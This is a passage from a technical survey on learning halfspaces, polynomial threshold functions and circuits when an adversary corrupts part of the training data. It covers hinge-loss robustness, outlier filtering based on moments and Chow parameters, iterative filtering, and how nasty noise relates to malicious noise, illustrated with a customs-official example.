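The target's normal vector points almost along the first axis, and the target has margin γ on both points. The noise rate is 16εγ. Half of the adversary's examples are the point (1, 0) with a negative label. The rest are the point a with a negative label, and their only purpose is to ensure that the loss has a minimum.

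A hypothesis v labels b correctly only if its first coordinate v₁ is positive. When v₁ = 0, both b and (1, 0) lie on the hypothesis's hyperplane, so the loss has the same slope at each. Increasing v₁ slightly lowers the loss on b in proportion to its length, γ, and raises the loss on (1, 0) in proportion to its length, 1. Weighted by how often each point appears, the decrease is about 2εγ and the increase is 8εγ. The total loss therefore increases with v₁ at v₁ = 0. Because the loss is convex, its minimum lies at a negative v₁, so the resulting hypothesis mislabels b and has error 2ε.

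With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the noise rate is 1.6 percent. About 20 percent of the examples are b with the correct label, and 0.8 percent are (1, 0) with the wrong label. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes would classify b correctly, but the convex loss gives the mislabeled examples more influence because they are 100 times as far from the origin. The argument also covers the usual regularizers, which penalize large coefficients.

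### Dense pancakes

Support vector machines minimize the hinge loss, and in practice they often work well despite bad data. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) explains this by a property of the clean data. The property requires most points to have many neighbours, unlike b, which is alone on its part of the first axis.

For a unit vector w, the score of a labelled example (x, y) is y(w · x), which is positive when w labels x correctly. The pancake around an example is the set of all examples whose scores are within τ of that example's score. If each x is multiplied by its label y, the pancake is a thin slab perpendicular to w. A pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean examples. Talwar's condition is that, for every unit vector w, all but a fraction β of the clean examples have a ρ-dense pancake.

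Suppose this holds with τ = γ/2 and the learner minimizes the ordinary hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(v · x)) over vectors v of length at most 1/γ. If the resulting vector mislabels a clean point with a dense pancake, a contradiction follows in four steps.

1. The point's score is at most 0, so its neighbours in the pancake have scores of at most γ/2. Since v has length at most 1/γ, y(v · x) is at most 1/2 for each of them, and each still has a positive loss.
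2. Moving v in the direction of u therefore reduces the loss on every neighbour at a rate of at least γ. Together they pull v towards u with a force of at least γρ(1 − η)n in a sample of n examples.
3. No other clean example pulls against u, because the target labels them all correctly.
4. At the minimum, the forces must balance, so the corrupted examples have to supply the opposing force. Each has length at most 1, so their total force is at most ηn. If η is smaller than γρ(1 − η), this isn't enough.

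This argument applies when v is shorter than 1/γ. If v has the maximum length, Talwar applies the same reasoning to the part of u perpendicular to v, which loses only a constant factor. Hinge loss therefore tolerates malicious or nasty noise at a rate of order γρ, and the hypothesis has error at most β.

The error β depends only on the clean data, so it can be much smaller than the noise rate. This is consistent with Long and Servedio's bound, because in their example the pancake around b can contain as little as a 2ε fraction of the clean data. With ρ = 2ε, Talwar's rate is again of order εγ.

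Log-concave clusters satisfy the condition with a constant ρ. Suppose a cluster has standard deviation 1/√d in every direction, so its points lie at distance about 1 from its centre. In any direction, all but a fraction β of the points are within order log(1/β)/√d of the centre, so a pancake of that width around almost any point contains most of the cluster. For a mixture of k clusters, ρ falls by a factor of k. Since the pancake can be at most half as wide as the margin, γ must be at least of order log(1/β)/√d.

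If the adversary can change only labels, Talwar obtains a constant noise rate. The corrupted points still come from the clusters, so they can't all point the same way. When the cluster centres are within order γ of the origin, m mislabelled points exert a force of at most order γm, up to logarithmic factors in the noise rate, instead of m. Both sides of the balance are then proportional to γ, so γ cancels from the noise rate. A malicious adversary can avoid this limit on the force by placing all its points at the same spot, at full length.

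### A constant rate under malicious noise

Shen removes this advantage by combining hinge loss with the soft outlier removal that Awasthi and colleagues used inside their bands. The clean data is an equal mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, each with standard deviation at most 1/√d in every direction and a centre within 2γ of the origin. The margin must satisfy

γ ≥ 16 · ln(2/ε)/√d.

The algorithm then tolerates any malicious noise rate up to 2^(−32), however small ε is. It has three steps and needs no bands or repeated rounds.

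1. Discard points that are much longer than clean points are likely to be.
2. Find weights between 0 and 1 that remove only a small share of the total weight and keep the weighted average of (w · x)² below σ² = 2(1/d + 4γ²) for every unit vector w.
3. Minimize the weighted hinge loss over vectors of length at most 1/γ.

If corrupted points make up at most a fraction ξ of the sample, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their total force to σ√ξ · n. Without weights it could be about ξn. The clean points in a dense pancake keep a total weight of at least (ρ − 2ξ)n, and Shen's version of the balance argument succeeds if

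(γ/4)(ρ − 2ξ) > σ√ξ.

The margin condition makes 1/√d much smaller than γ, so σ is less than 3γ. The factor γ then cancels, leaving a condition on ξ and ρ alone. Since ρ is at least 1/256 for 64 clusters, some constant noise rate satisfies this condition.

Shen's advance is that the tolerated noise rate no longer shrinks with the margin or with ε, but the published constant is tiny, at 2^(−32), or about one corrupted example in 4.3 billion. Talwar's analysis of unweighted hinge loss gives a much better guarantee for moderate margins. With ρ = 1/256 and γ = 0.1, it allows a noise rate of about 0.03 percent on points of length at most 1, and this rate falls below 2^(−32) only when γ is less than about 0.00000007. Shen did not optimize the constant but says that this approach cannot bring it close to 1/2.

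The accuracy still depends on the margin, however. For ε = 0.01, the margin has to be 85 times the standard deviation of a cluster. In terms of γ and d, the condition guarantees an error of 2e^(−γ√d/16), which is about 0.4 percent for γ = 0.1 and a million dimensions. More data alone is not enough to guarantee a smaller error, because the data must also be better separated. The sample size is of order d, up to logarithmic factors in d, 1/ε and 1/δ.

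A strict margin also rules out Gaussian clusters, because their tails cross every hyperplane. Shen covers them with a second theorem, which requires only that the cluster centres be at least order log²(d/(εδ))/√d from the boundary. The clean points in the sample then have a margin with high probability.

Zeng and Shen's sparse version, *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, requires dense pancakes only for a restricted set of directions w. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) adapts pancakes and the hinge loss to problems with more than two labels.

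### Why this does not contradict Kearns and Li

A constant noise rate for every ε does not contradict the limit of ε/(1 + ε), because Shen's assumptions exclude the pairs of targets that Kearns and Li's proof uses. The targets in such a pair are both plausible and disagree only about a rare kind of point, which has probability η/(1 − η), so the adversary can balance the true and false labels of that point.

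A log-concave cluster has no gaps, so a hyperplane with a margin can't pass through it, and each possible target must give the whole cluster one label. If two targets disagree about any clean points, they disagree about at least one entire cluster, which holds at least 1/64 of the data. Balancing the labels on that cluster would take a noise rate of at least 1/65, or about 1.5 percent, far more than 2^(−32). At the customs post, nervous travellers without cameras could then not be a rare group with a label of their own.

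The limit on the number of clusters is necessary. Li shows that if the number can grow to about 1/η, the adversary can again find a cluster small enough to make ambiguous, even when the data has a margin. No learner can then guarantee an expected error below η/(2(1 − η)), the error that Blanc's randomized hypotheses achieve for any distribution.

### Corruption that a variance test misses

Shen bounds the force of the corrupted points at order σ√η per example. If the corrupted points resembled typical clean points, their force would be only of order ση. In an August 2026 preprint, Li asks whether better weights could close this gap and proves that a variance test alone cannot.

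In Li's construction, a fraction of about 2η of the clean data lies in two small clusters, at distances of σ/√η on either side of the origin. The adversary adds ηn points drawn from the same clusters. Their contribution to the variance is

η · (σ/√η)² = σ²,

which is no more than the test has to allow. The learner can't tell the corrupted points from their clean neighbours without using labels, and it may remove only a limited amount of weight. On average, at least a third of the corrupted weight survives, and its force is of order

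ηn · σ/√η = σ√η · n.

Checking the fourth moment, the average of (w · x)⁴, would reveal these points. Suppose clean data has standard deviation 1 in some direction and the adversary places 0.01 percent of the sample at 100 standard deviations. This adds 0.0001 · 100² = 1 to the variance, which only doubles it, but adds 0.0001 · 100⁴ = 10,000 to the fourth moment, which would be 3 for clean Gaussian data.

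Li therefore replaces the variance test with a limit on the average of (w · x)^(2t). To enforce it in every direction, the algorithm looks for a proof that writes the gap between the limit and the weighted moment as a sum of squares of polynomials. Semidefinite programming can find such a proof in time n^O(t). Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, then reduces the force of the corrupted points to order

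t · σ · η^(1 − 1/(2t)) · n.

For t = 1, this is Shen's bound. At a noise rate of 0.01 percent, the power of η is 0.01 for t = 1, 0.001 for t = 2 and about 0.0005 for t = 3. The ideal value is 0.0001.

This raises the constant noise rate that the method can tolerate. In Li's analysis, the rate is proportional to c² for t = 1, c^(4/3) for t = 2 and c^(6/5) for t = 3, where c is a small constant of order γρ/σ. If c is 0.0001, these powers are 0.00000001, 0.000005 and 0.00002. The factor t in the force offsets some of the gain, and the guaranteed rate never exceeds ρ/4, which is about 0.1 percent for ρ = 1/256.

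### How far moments can see into the tail

Li also studies the factor log(1/ε) in Shen's margin condition. To reach error ε, almost all clean points need dense pancakes, including points far in the tail. Li proves that the first 2t moments can't be used to certify that a pancake is dense if the pancake lies too far out for the degree.

With t = 1, for example, a standard Gaussian and a fair coin toss that gives −1 or 1 both have mean 0 and variance 1. The coin toss never lands between 2 and 3, so the mean and variance alone don't guarantee that a slab there contains data. In general, some distribution on t + 1 points has the same first 2t moments as the clean data and puts no weight on any slab beyond its outermost point. To certify pancakes out to where only a fraction ε of the data remains, a moment-based method needs t of order log(1/ε), or a margin of at least order √log(1/ε)/√d.

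Li presents this as the reason for the logarithm in Shen's condition. The connection is looser than for the variance test, because Shen's algorithm never checks that the pancakes are dense. Shen's proof derives their density from the assumption that the clusters are log-concave, which constrains the data more than a few moments do.

For distributions with Gaussian-like tails, Li also claims, as a matching positive result, that moments of order (c/s)² are enough to certify a slab at distance c when the standard deviation is s. This claim relies on an estimate, which Li does not prove, of how small the mean square of a degree-t polynomial can be if its absolute value must be at least 1 everywhere outside the slab. Li cites classical work on orthogonal polynomials in support but does not derive the required constant. The impossibility results do not depend on this estimate.

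Both barriers apply only to methods that learn about the clean distribution through a fixed number of moments, and the barrier for outlier removal also assumes that the method ignores labels. They don't cover, for example, methods that filter the data repeatedly as the hypothesis improves. Shen expects that using the reweighted hinge loss inside localization's shrinking bands would reduce the required margin to order 1/√d, and Li leaves open whether localization can avoid the barrier.

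## Nasty noise and richer concept classes

Before 2017, halfspaces through the origin were the only high-dimensional geometric class with an efficient learner whose error under malicious noise did not grow with the dimension d. In *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) extended this guarantee to halfspaces in any position, rules with curved boundaries, and intersections of halfspaces. They proved their results directly for nasty noise, which matters because Blanc and colleagues showed that a learner designed for malicious noise on one known distribution may fail under nasty noise. A second line of work then reduced the error to nearly 2η for many more classes, including Boolean circuits, but the learners take much longer to run.

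### Curved boundaries and Chow parameters

A polynomial threshold function (PTF) of degree q labels a point x by the sign of a polynomial p(x) of degree at most q. PTFs of degree 1 are halfspaces. With degree 2, the boundary can be an ellipse, so the official could flag travellers whose luggage weight and length of stay fall outside a normal range. On clean data, PTFs of fixed degree are as easy to learn as halfspaces, because the learner can treat each monomial, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, as a separate coordinate and use linear programming.

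The degree-q Chow parameters of a target f, whose labels are +1 and −1, are the averages

E[f(x) · m(x)],

one for each monomial m of degree at most q. For two attributes and q = 2, there are six of them, which measure how the label correlates with 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². For d attributes there are at most (d + 1)^q.

These numbers determine a PTF. Suppose the target is f = sign(p), and a hypothesis g with values between −1 and 1 has the same Chow parameters. Since p is a weighted sum of monomials, E[(f − g)p] = 0. Wherever f and g differ, f − g has the same sign as f, and therefore as p, so (f − g)p is positive. Its average can be zero only if f and g agree almost everywhere.

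With estimated parameters, the average is small but not necessarily zero. Scale p so that its mean square is 1, and suppose that E[(f − g)p] is at most κ. Then f and g can still differ, but mostly close to the boundary, where |p| is small. For Gaussian inputs, |p| is below t with probability at most of order q · t^(1/q). The exponent 1/q already appears for the polynomial x^q, whose absolute value is below t when |x| is below t^(1/q). Choosing t to balance this bound against the one from κ gives an error of order q · κ^(1/(q+1)).

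### Filtering on known moments

The natural estimate of a Chow parameter is the average of y · m(x) over the sample. As with averaging on the sphere, flipped labels alone change this estimate only slightly, but a nasty adversary can distort it more by adding points at which some polynomial is very large.

Such points may look normal in every single direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a standard Gaussian point has a squared length of about 10,000, give or take 141. Suppose the adversary replaces 1 percent of the sample with points of squared length 11,414 in random directions. This raises the variance in each direction by only about 0.1 percent. But the polynomial

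p(x) = (‖x‖² − 10,000)/141.4,

whose mean square on clean data is 1, equals 10 at every false point, so its mean square on the received sample is about 2.

Diakonikolas and colleagues search for such polynomials. They assume the learner knows the clean distribution's moments up to degree 2q, because p² has degree 2q. Their algorithm works as follows, with every polynomial scaled to have mean square 1 on clean data.

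1. Delete each point at which some polynomial of degree at most q is extremely large.
2. Find the polynomial p whose mean square on the remaining sample is largest.
3. If this mean square exceeds 1 by no more than order η · log^q(1/η), go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, find a cutoff T that |p(x)| exceeds over four times as often as it could on clean data. Delete all points above the cutoff and return to step 2.
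5. Average y · m(x) over the remaining points for each monomial m.

Step 2 is an eigenvalue computation, like the search for the direction of largest variance on the sphere. In the example, a cutoff of 5 removes all the false points, while a clean point exceeds it with probability less than one in a million. In general, at least two thirds of the points that a pass deletes are corrupted.

When the algorithm stops, the surviving corrupted points contribute at most about η · log^q(1/η) to the mean square of any polynomial. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, they shift its correlation with the label by at most about

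√(η · η log^q(1/η)) = η · log^(q/2)(1/η).

The clean points that the adversary deleted cause a shift of at most the same order. The looser variance test for the sphere allowed a shift of order √η. For q = 1 and η = 0.1 percent, ignoring constants, the looser test's bound is about 3 percent and the new bound is about 0.3 percent.

### From correlations back to a rule

For a halfspace under Gaussian inputs, the degree-1 correlations form a vector that points along the hyperplane's normal, and the share of positive labels gives the hyperplane's distance from the origin. Learning the halfspace this way gives an error of order η√log(1/η), and a version of localization removes the logarithmic factor.

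For higher degrees, Diakonikolas and colleagues use an iterative method from earlier work. The hypothesis is a polynomial clipped to lie between −1 and 1. In each round, the learner estimates the hypothesis's Chow parameters, compares them with the target's, and adjusts the polynomial's coefficients to reduce the difference. It can estimate the hypothesis's parameters by labeling the points in the corrupted sample with the current hypothesis and running the same filter, since at most about a fraction η of those points are bad. After on the order of 1/κ² rounds, the two sets of parameters nearly match, and the learner outputs the sign of the polynomial.

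For PTFs, the resulting error is of order q² · η^(1/(q+1)), up to logarithmic factors, and the running time is polynomial in d^q and 1/η. Ignoring constants, 90 percent accuracy requires a noise rate below 0.1 percent for q = 2 and below 0.01 percent for q = 3. Some pairs of PTFs disagree on about a κ^(1/q) fraction of inputs even though their Chow parameters differ by only κ. This limits any method that uses only Chow parameters, so better filtering would not help much.

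### Intersections of halfspaces

An intersection of k halfspaces labels a point positive if all k do. Nobody knows of an efficient distribution-free learner for intersections of two halfspaces, even without noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm with a nontrivial guarantee for learning intersections of halfspaces under malicious or nasty noise when the inputs are Gaussian.

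Such an intersection depends on x only through k directions, the normals of its hyperplanes. If w is perpendicular to all these normals, the label is uncorrelated with every function of w · x. In the relevant directions, the correlations of degree 1 and 2 reveal a dependence. For example, the label for the slab −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 is uncorrelated with x₁ by symmetry, but it is correlated with x₁² because x₁ has a variance of 0.29 among the positive points instead of 1.

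The algorithm uses the filter to estimate these correlations and finds the k + 1 directions in which they are strongest. It then takes a fine grid of intersections within the subspace they span and tests each one on the data. This search takes time (k/η)^O(k²), and the rest of the algorithm takes time polynomial in d, k and 1/η.

This works only if a direction with nearly zero correlations hardly affects the label. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove this, but with a large loss, and the final error is of order k^(4/11) · η^(1/11), up to logarithmic factors. Even if k^(4/11) is treated as a constant, an error of 10 percent requires a noise rate of about one in 100 billion. The result shows that the error can tend to zero with η regardless of the dimension, but the bound gives little information at realistic noise rates.

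### Polynomial thresholds with few relevant attributes

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Low-Degree Polynomial Threshold Functions with Nasty Noise*, reduce the sample size needed to learn PTFs that depend on only s of the d attributes. They express the Chow parameters in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian inputs. They do this because E[f · (xⱼ² − 1)] is always zero for an irrelevant attribute xⱼ, whereas E[f · xⱼ²] equals E[f], which can be nonzero. With d = 1,000, s = 5 and degree q = 2, at most 21 of the 501,501 Hermite correlations can be nonzero.

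The filter can then sum the squares of a limited number of entries in the matrix that compares the sample's moments with their clean values. If the sum is small, the estimates are accurate. If it is large, these entries define a polynomial of degree 2q that can be used to find corrupted points.

According to their abstract, Zeng and Shen need on the order of

(s^(4q)/ε^(2q)) · log^(5q) d

examples and tolerate a noise rate of order ε^q. The number of examples depends only logarithmically on d, but the power is high. For q = 2 and d = 1,000, the logarithmic factor alone is about 250 million, so the saving appears only in very high dimensions. The running time remains (dq/ε)^O(q).

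### Low-degree approximators

Chow parameters describe the target itself. Another approach is to fit a polynomial that merely approximates the target, and this covers many rules that are not low-degree PTFs. A class has degree-ℓ approximators with error α under D if, for every target f in it, some polynomial p of degree at most ℓ satisfies

E[(f(x) − p(x))²] ≤ α.

For the sign of a single Gaussian coordinate, the best cubic approximator is 1.197x − 0.133x³, with an error of 0.26. The error falls slowly as the degree rises, and reaching 0.01 takes a degree of about 2,600.

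Kalai and colleagues had used approximators for agnostic learning. Their algorithm, L₁ polynomial regression, finds the polynomial P of degree at most ℓ that minimizes the average of |y − P(x)|, then predicts +1 wherever P exceeds a well-chosen threshold. The fraction of the sample that it misclassifies is at most half the average loss. A flipped label adds at most 2 to the total loss of the approximator p, so it raises the bound on the number of mistakes by at most one.

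A corrupted point can do far more damage. At x = 10, the cubic above equals about −121, although the correct label is 1. A single correctly labeled example there adds as much error as 61 ordinary mistakes, so the regression may return a completely different polynomial.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models*, addressed this problem for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and any number of inputs per gate. DNF formulas are circuits of this kind with two layers. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had shown how to learn such circuits from clean, uniformly distributed inputs in quasipolynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

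The extension to nasty noise relies on a theorem by Mark Braverman that gives two low-degree "sandwiching polynomials" for each circuit, one never above it and one never below it, with a small average gap between them. The learner deletes points until every non-negative low-degree polynomial with a small average on clean data also has a small average on the remaining sample. The gap is one of these polynomials, so its average stays small. Since the circuit lies between the two polynomials at every point, including the adversary's, the lower polynomial still fits the circuit well on the remaining sample, and regression succeeds.

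Many classes have good polynomial approximators but much worse sandwiching polynomials. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, showed that ordinary approximators are enough. If a polynomial p approximates a function with values ±1, then p² − 1 has a small average absolute value on clean data, and a filter can keep the average of p² − 1 small on the received sample too. The corrupted points that survive the filter then cannot make |p| large enough to ruin the regression.

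### One step of the filter

The learner doesn't know p, so it has to control every polynomial that might matter. To do this, it needs a reference sample, which is a separate set of unlabelled points from the clean distribution. At the customs post, this would be a set of traveller descriptions that no adversary has altered, with no record of who was a smuggler.

The filter considers all polynomials of degree at most 2ℓ whose absolute value is small on average over the reference sample and whose mean square is not too large. It first deletes received points at which any of these polynomials is extremely large, then repeats the following steps.

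1. Find the polynomial r in this family with the largest average over the remaining received points.
2. If this average is small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff such that |r| exceeds it on the received sample at least twice as often as on the reference sample, plus a small allowance for chance.
4. Delete the received points above the cutoff.

Suppose the official has 10,000 labelled records, and |r| exceeds some cutoff on 60 of them but on only 0.1 percent of the reference sample. Then about 10 of the 60 are clean, so deleting all 60 removes about 50 corrupted records.

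A suitable cutoff always exists when the average of |r| on the received sample is too large. The average of |r| on either sample equals the area under the curve that gives, for each cutoff, the share of points where |r| exceeds it. Suppose the received sample's curve were at most twice as high as the reference curve at every cutoff, apart from the allowance. Then the average of |r| on the received sample would be at most about twice its small value on the reference sample, and the filter would already have stopped.

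### Why the error is 2η + ξ

With 1,000 records and η = 0.05, the adversary has replaced 50. If the filter deletes 30 of these false records, it also deletes at most about 30 clean ones, because at most half of the records it deletes are clean, apart from a small allowance. The other 20 false records remain.

On the remaining sample, the approximator p has almost no loss on the clean records. On the 20 false ones, p² averages at most about 1, so |y − p(x)| averages at most about 2, and the total loss is at most about 40. Regression finds a polynomial with no greater loss. The number of mistakes is at most half the total loss, so the resulting rule makes at most about 20 mistakes on the remaining sample.

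In the worst case, these 20 mistakes all fall on clean records, and the rule is also wrong about the 30 clean records that the filter deleted and the 50 that the adversary replaced. That makes 100 mistakes on the original clean sample, an error of 10 percent, or 2η. The total would be the same however many false records the filter caught, because it may delete one clean record for each false record it removes. The allowances add up to less than ξ, so the final error is at most 2η + ξ, where 2η is the optimum for deterministic hypotheses.

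### Running times

A polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has up to (d + 1)^ℓ coefficients, and for fixed ξ and δ the algorithm runs in time d^O(ℓ). It works for any clean distribution that is hypercontractive, meaning that the average size of a low-degree polynomial limits how large its high moments can be. Gaussians, log-concave distributions and independent random bits are all hypercontractive.

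The proof needs approximators with error α of order ξ⁴ because it takes two successive square roots, the first of α to bound the average of |p² − 1| and the second to bound the effect on the regression. For halfspaces, ℓ grows like 1/α², so the exponent grows like 1/ξ⁸.

In 2026, Klivans and colleagues reduced these exponents with a different algorithm. Its randomized hypotheses also lower 2η to η. In the table, Õ hides logarithmic factors, and the circuits have t layers and size s.

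| Class | Clean inputs | Running time, 2025 | Running time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(log(k)/ξ⁸) | d^Õ(log(k)/ξ²) |
| PTFs of degree q | Gaussian | d^Õ(q²/ξ⁸) | d^Õ(q²/ξ²) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | d^Õ(√d/ξ⁸) | d^Õ(√d/ξ) |
| Constant-depth circuits | Uniform bits | d^O((log s)^(t−1) · log(1/ξ)) | d^O((log s)^(t−1) · log(1/ξ)) |

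For intersections of halfspaces, the best earlier algorithm with error proportional to η had an exponent of order k⁶/ξ⁴ and guaranteed only an error of at most 4η + ξ. There was no nontrivial algorithm for learning monotone functions, whose output never changes from 1 to 0 when an input changes from 0 to 1, with nasty noise. The 2024 method for circuits already achieved 2η + ξ, but its exponent contained a higher power of log s.

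Agnostic learning requires only the weaker condition that the approximator's average absolute error E|f − p| is small. The 2026 paper shows that such approximators also suffice under nasty noise when inputs are Gaussian or uniform bits, although the exponent rises from order ℓ to order ℓ²/ξ⁴. Efficient agnostic learners that use only statistical queries are known to require these approximators for all natural classes, so any natural class they can learn is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise for fixed ξ.

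### More false examples than true ones

The filter can work even when most of the sample is false, provided the adversary can only add examples, not remove them. The 2025 paper calls this heavy contamination. Suppose the sample has 1,000 clean examples and 2,000 added ones, and the best rule in the class disagrees with 60 of the 3,000. The learner's error is then guaranteed to be at most 60/1,000, or 6 percent, plus ξ.

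Ordinary approximators are not enough under heavy contamination, because the argument about p² relies on corrupted points being a minority. The algorithm for this setting therefore requires sandwiching polynomials. Monotone functions have low-degree approximators, but the paper proves that any learner would need a number of examples exponential in d to learn them in this setting.

### The cost of near-optimal error

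All these methods depend on knowing what clean inputs look like. The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues requires the moments of the distribution. Iterative filtering requires clean reference points, and the number required also grows like d^O(ℓ). The official would have to collect these points separately from the labelled records. If travel habits changed in the meantime, the filter might delete clean records because they differed from the reference sample.

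Keeping the excess error ξ small also requires a long running time. Even with the 2026 exponent, learning a single halfspace with ξ = 0.1 takes time of order d^100, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, and halving ξ raises this to d^400. The method based on Chow parameters learns the same halfspace in time polynomial in d and 1/η, but its error is an unspecified constant times η instead of 2η + ξ. Lower bounds for agnostic learning suggest that much of this gap in running time is unavoidable, since near-optimal error often seems to require an exponent that grows with 1/ξ even when the adversary can change only labels.

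## Whether nasty noise is harder than malicious noise

In nasty noise, the adversary chooses which examples to overwrite. How much more damage this allows than malicious noise depends on whether the learner knows the distribution. Blanc and colleagues prove that if a learner has to succeed on every distribution, an efficient learner for malicious noise yields an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same noise rate. If the distribution is fixed, the noise rates that efficient learners can tolerate may differ between the two models by any constant factor.

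The question is interesting only for efficient learners. With unlimited computing time, ERM can handle both kinds of noise, and its error of 2η under nasty noise is less than twice its error of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. But ERM is too slow for many classes. Researchers had two general ways of building efficient learners, smooth boosting and rerunning a learner until its sample is clean, but had justified them only for malicious noise. This suggested that nasty noise might be much harder to handle efficiently.

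### Converting a distribution-free learner

Suppose an efficient distribution-free learner reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η. The conversion by Blanc and colleagues then gives an efficient learner with error of about

ε(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at rate η. "About" stands for a factor that can be as close to 1 as desired. If the original learner has the best error a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee, ε = η/(1 − η), the formula gives η + η = 2η, which is also the best possible for deterministic hypotheses under nasty noise. Blanc later proved that no conversion can avoid the added η, even with randomized hypotheses.

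A nasty adversary has two advantages over a malicious one. It can remove clean examples of its choice, and it sees the whole sample before it acts. The proof deals with these advantages one at a time, by showing that the learner withstands a series of adversaries:

1. **Huber contamination.** In this model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the adversary fixes a distribution of false examples in advance, and each example comes from it with probability η. A malicious adversary can do the same thing, so a learner for malicious noise withstands it.
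2. **Total variation noise.** The adversary takes a share η of the probability away from the clean distribution and puts it wherever it likes. The learner then receives independent examples from the result. A distribution-free learner copes because the removal only changes which clean distribution it faces.
3. **Fixed-rate nasty noise.** The adversary sees a finished sample of m examples and replaces ηm of them. The learner copes if it requests a much larger sample than it needs and uses a random part of it.
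4. **Nasty noise.** The number of replaced examples is now binomial, so it may exceed ηm. The surplus is of order √m, and a small random part of the sample is unlikely to contain any of it.

The formula for the error comes from total variation noise. Suppose that 5 percent of travellers arrive on a night ferry and η is 0.05. The adversary removes these travellers from the distribution and substitutes false records. The other 95 percent of the data consists of true records of the remaining travellers. Huber contamination would produce exactly the same data at a port without a night ferry, and a distribution-free learner has to handle that port too, with error at most ε. At the port with the ferry, the learner is therefore wrong about at most a fraction ε of the 95 percent who don't take it, and perhaps about everyone who does.

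A learner designed for one known distribution has no guarantee under a different one, so the argument fails when D is fixed.

### What an adversary gains from seeing the sample

The step to fixed-rate nasty noise uses a general theorem. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare adaptive adversaries, which see the sample before they corrupt it, with oblivious ones, which must choose a corrupted distribution before anyone draws the sample. If an algorithm that uses n examples withstands an oblivious adversary, it also withstands the corresponding adaptive adversary when it runs on n random examples from a sample of size

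m of order n⁴ · (log |X|)²/β⁴.

Here |X| is the number of possible examples and β is the permitted increase in the failure probability.

The adversary can coordinate its changes without knowing which n examples the algorithm will use. Suppose each example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adversary may change half of them. It can find the more common value in the sample and change all the other examples to match. Any two examples the algorithm picks will then agree, and they are equally likely to be 0s or 1s. No single distribution chosen in advance has this effect, because two independent examples that are each 0 with probability 1/2 would disagree half the time.

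An oblivious adversary can achieve the same effect by tossing a coin to decide whether to make every record 0 or every record 1. Blanc and Valiant prove more generally that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is nearly equivalent to an oblivious one that picks its strategy at random. Picking at random doesn't make an adversary stronger, since at least one of the strategies does as much damage as the average.

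The proof finds these strategies by fixing the values of a small number of examples in the corrupted sample. By the pinning lemma, small groups of the remaining examples are then almost independent, so they resemble draws from a single distribution. Each way of fixing the values gives one strategy. Fixing too few examples would leave too much dependence, while fixing too many could leave a distribution that the oblivious adversary is not allowed to choose. With a sample size of order n⁴, the number of fixed examples can be chosen to avoid both problems.

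The conversion is efficient only in the sense that it is polynomial. For n = 100 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a trillion examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of examples, m, doesn't depend on the domain size if the adversary has only a few options for each example. When the adversary can only reverse labels, as in nasty classification noise, m is of order n⁴/β⁴.

Some statistical tasks require polynomially larger samples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one. Suppose the official wants to estimate how many different people use a border crossing, and everyone crosses equally often. A sample of 10,000 crossings contains about 50 repeat visits if there are a million people and about 12 if there are four million. An adaptive adversary can find and delete the 50 repeats, which make up only 0.5 percent of the sample, but an oblivious adversary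 can't target them. Blanc and Valiant prove that estimating the number of people, M, takes on the order of √M records against oblivious deletion and M against adaptive deletion, up to logarithmic factors.

A malicious adversary lies between the two because it sees earlier examples but not later ones. By the same theorem, letting it see the entire sample and all the positions it controls makes learning harder by at most polynomial factors. The main difference between nasty and malicious noise is therefore that a nasty adversary can choose which clean examples to remove.

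### Raising confidence without a holdout set

The factor 1/β⁴ grows quickly as the failure probability shrinks. The usual remedy is to run the learner several times and test the resulting hypotheses on a holdout set. This can fail under nasty noise, and Blanc and colleagues construct a learner for which it fails.

In a customs version of their example, the true rule is either "everyone is a smuggler" or "nobody is", and there are 100 times as many possible travellers as records in the sample. The learner finds the majority label and usually returns the rule that gives everyone this label, which is correct. But with probability about ε, it instead looks for a record that contains a list of travellers, a kind of record that never occurs in clean data. It then gives the majority label to the travellers on the list and the opposite label to everyone else. The learner's expected error is at most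 ε because it does this so rarely.

The adversary replaces some records with a list of every traveller in the sample, including those in the holdout set, and gives these false records the correct label. A hypothesis based on the list is right about the entire holdout set but wrong about at least 99 percent of all travellers. Since every hypothesis gets a perfect score, the official can only choose one at random. The official picks one of these bad hypotheses with probability about ε, no matter how many times the learner has run.

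The official can fix this by not using a holdout set. Instead, the official shuffles the records, divides them into k groups and runs the learner on each group to get k hypotheses. To label a traveller, the official picks one of them at random. The error of this randomized hypothesis is the average of the k errors. In the example, about a fraction ε of the hypotheses are bad, so the error is close to ε almost every time.

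It is less obvious that this works for every learner, because the same adversary has corrupted all k groups and their errors may be related. But after the shuffle, the clean versions of the groups are independent of one another, and so are the numbers of corrupted records in them. The adversary controls only how these numbers are matched to the clean groups. For example, it can corrupt more records when the clean sample is especially vulnerable.

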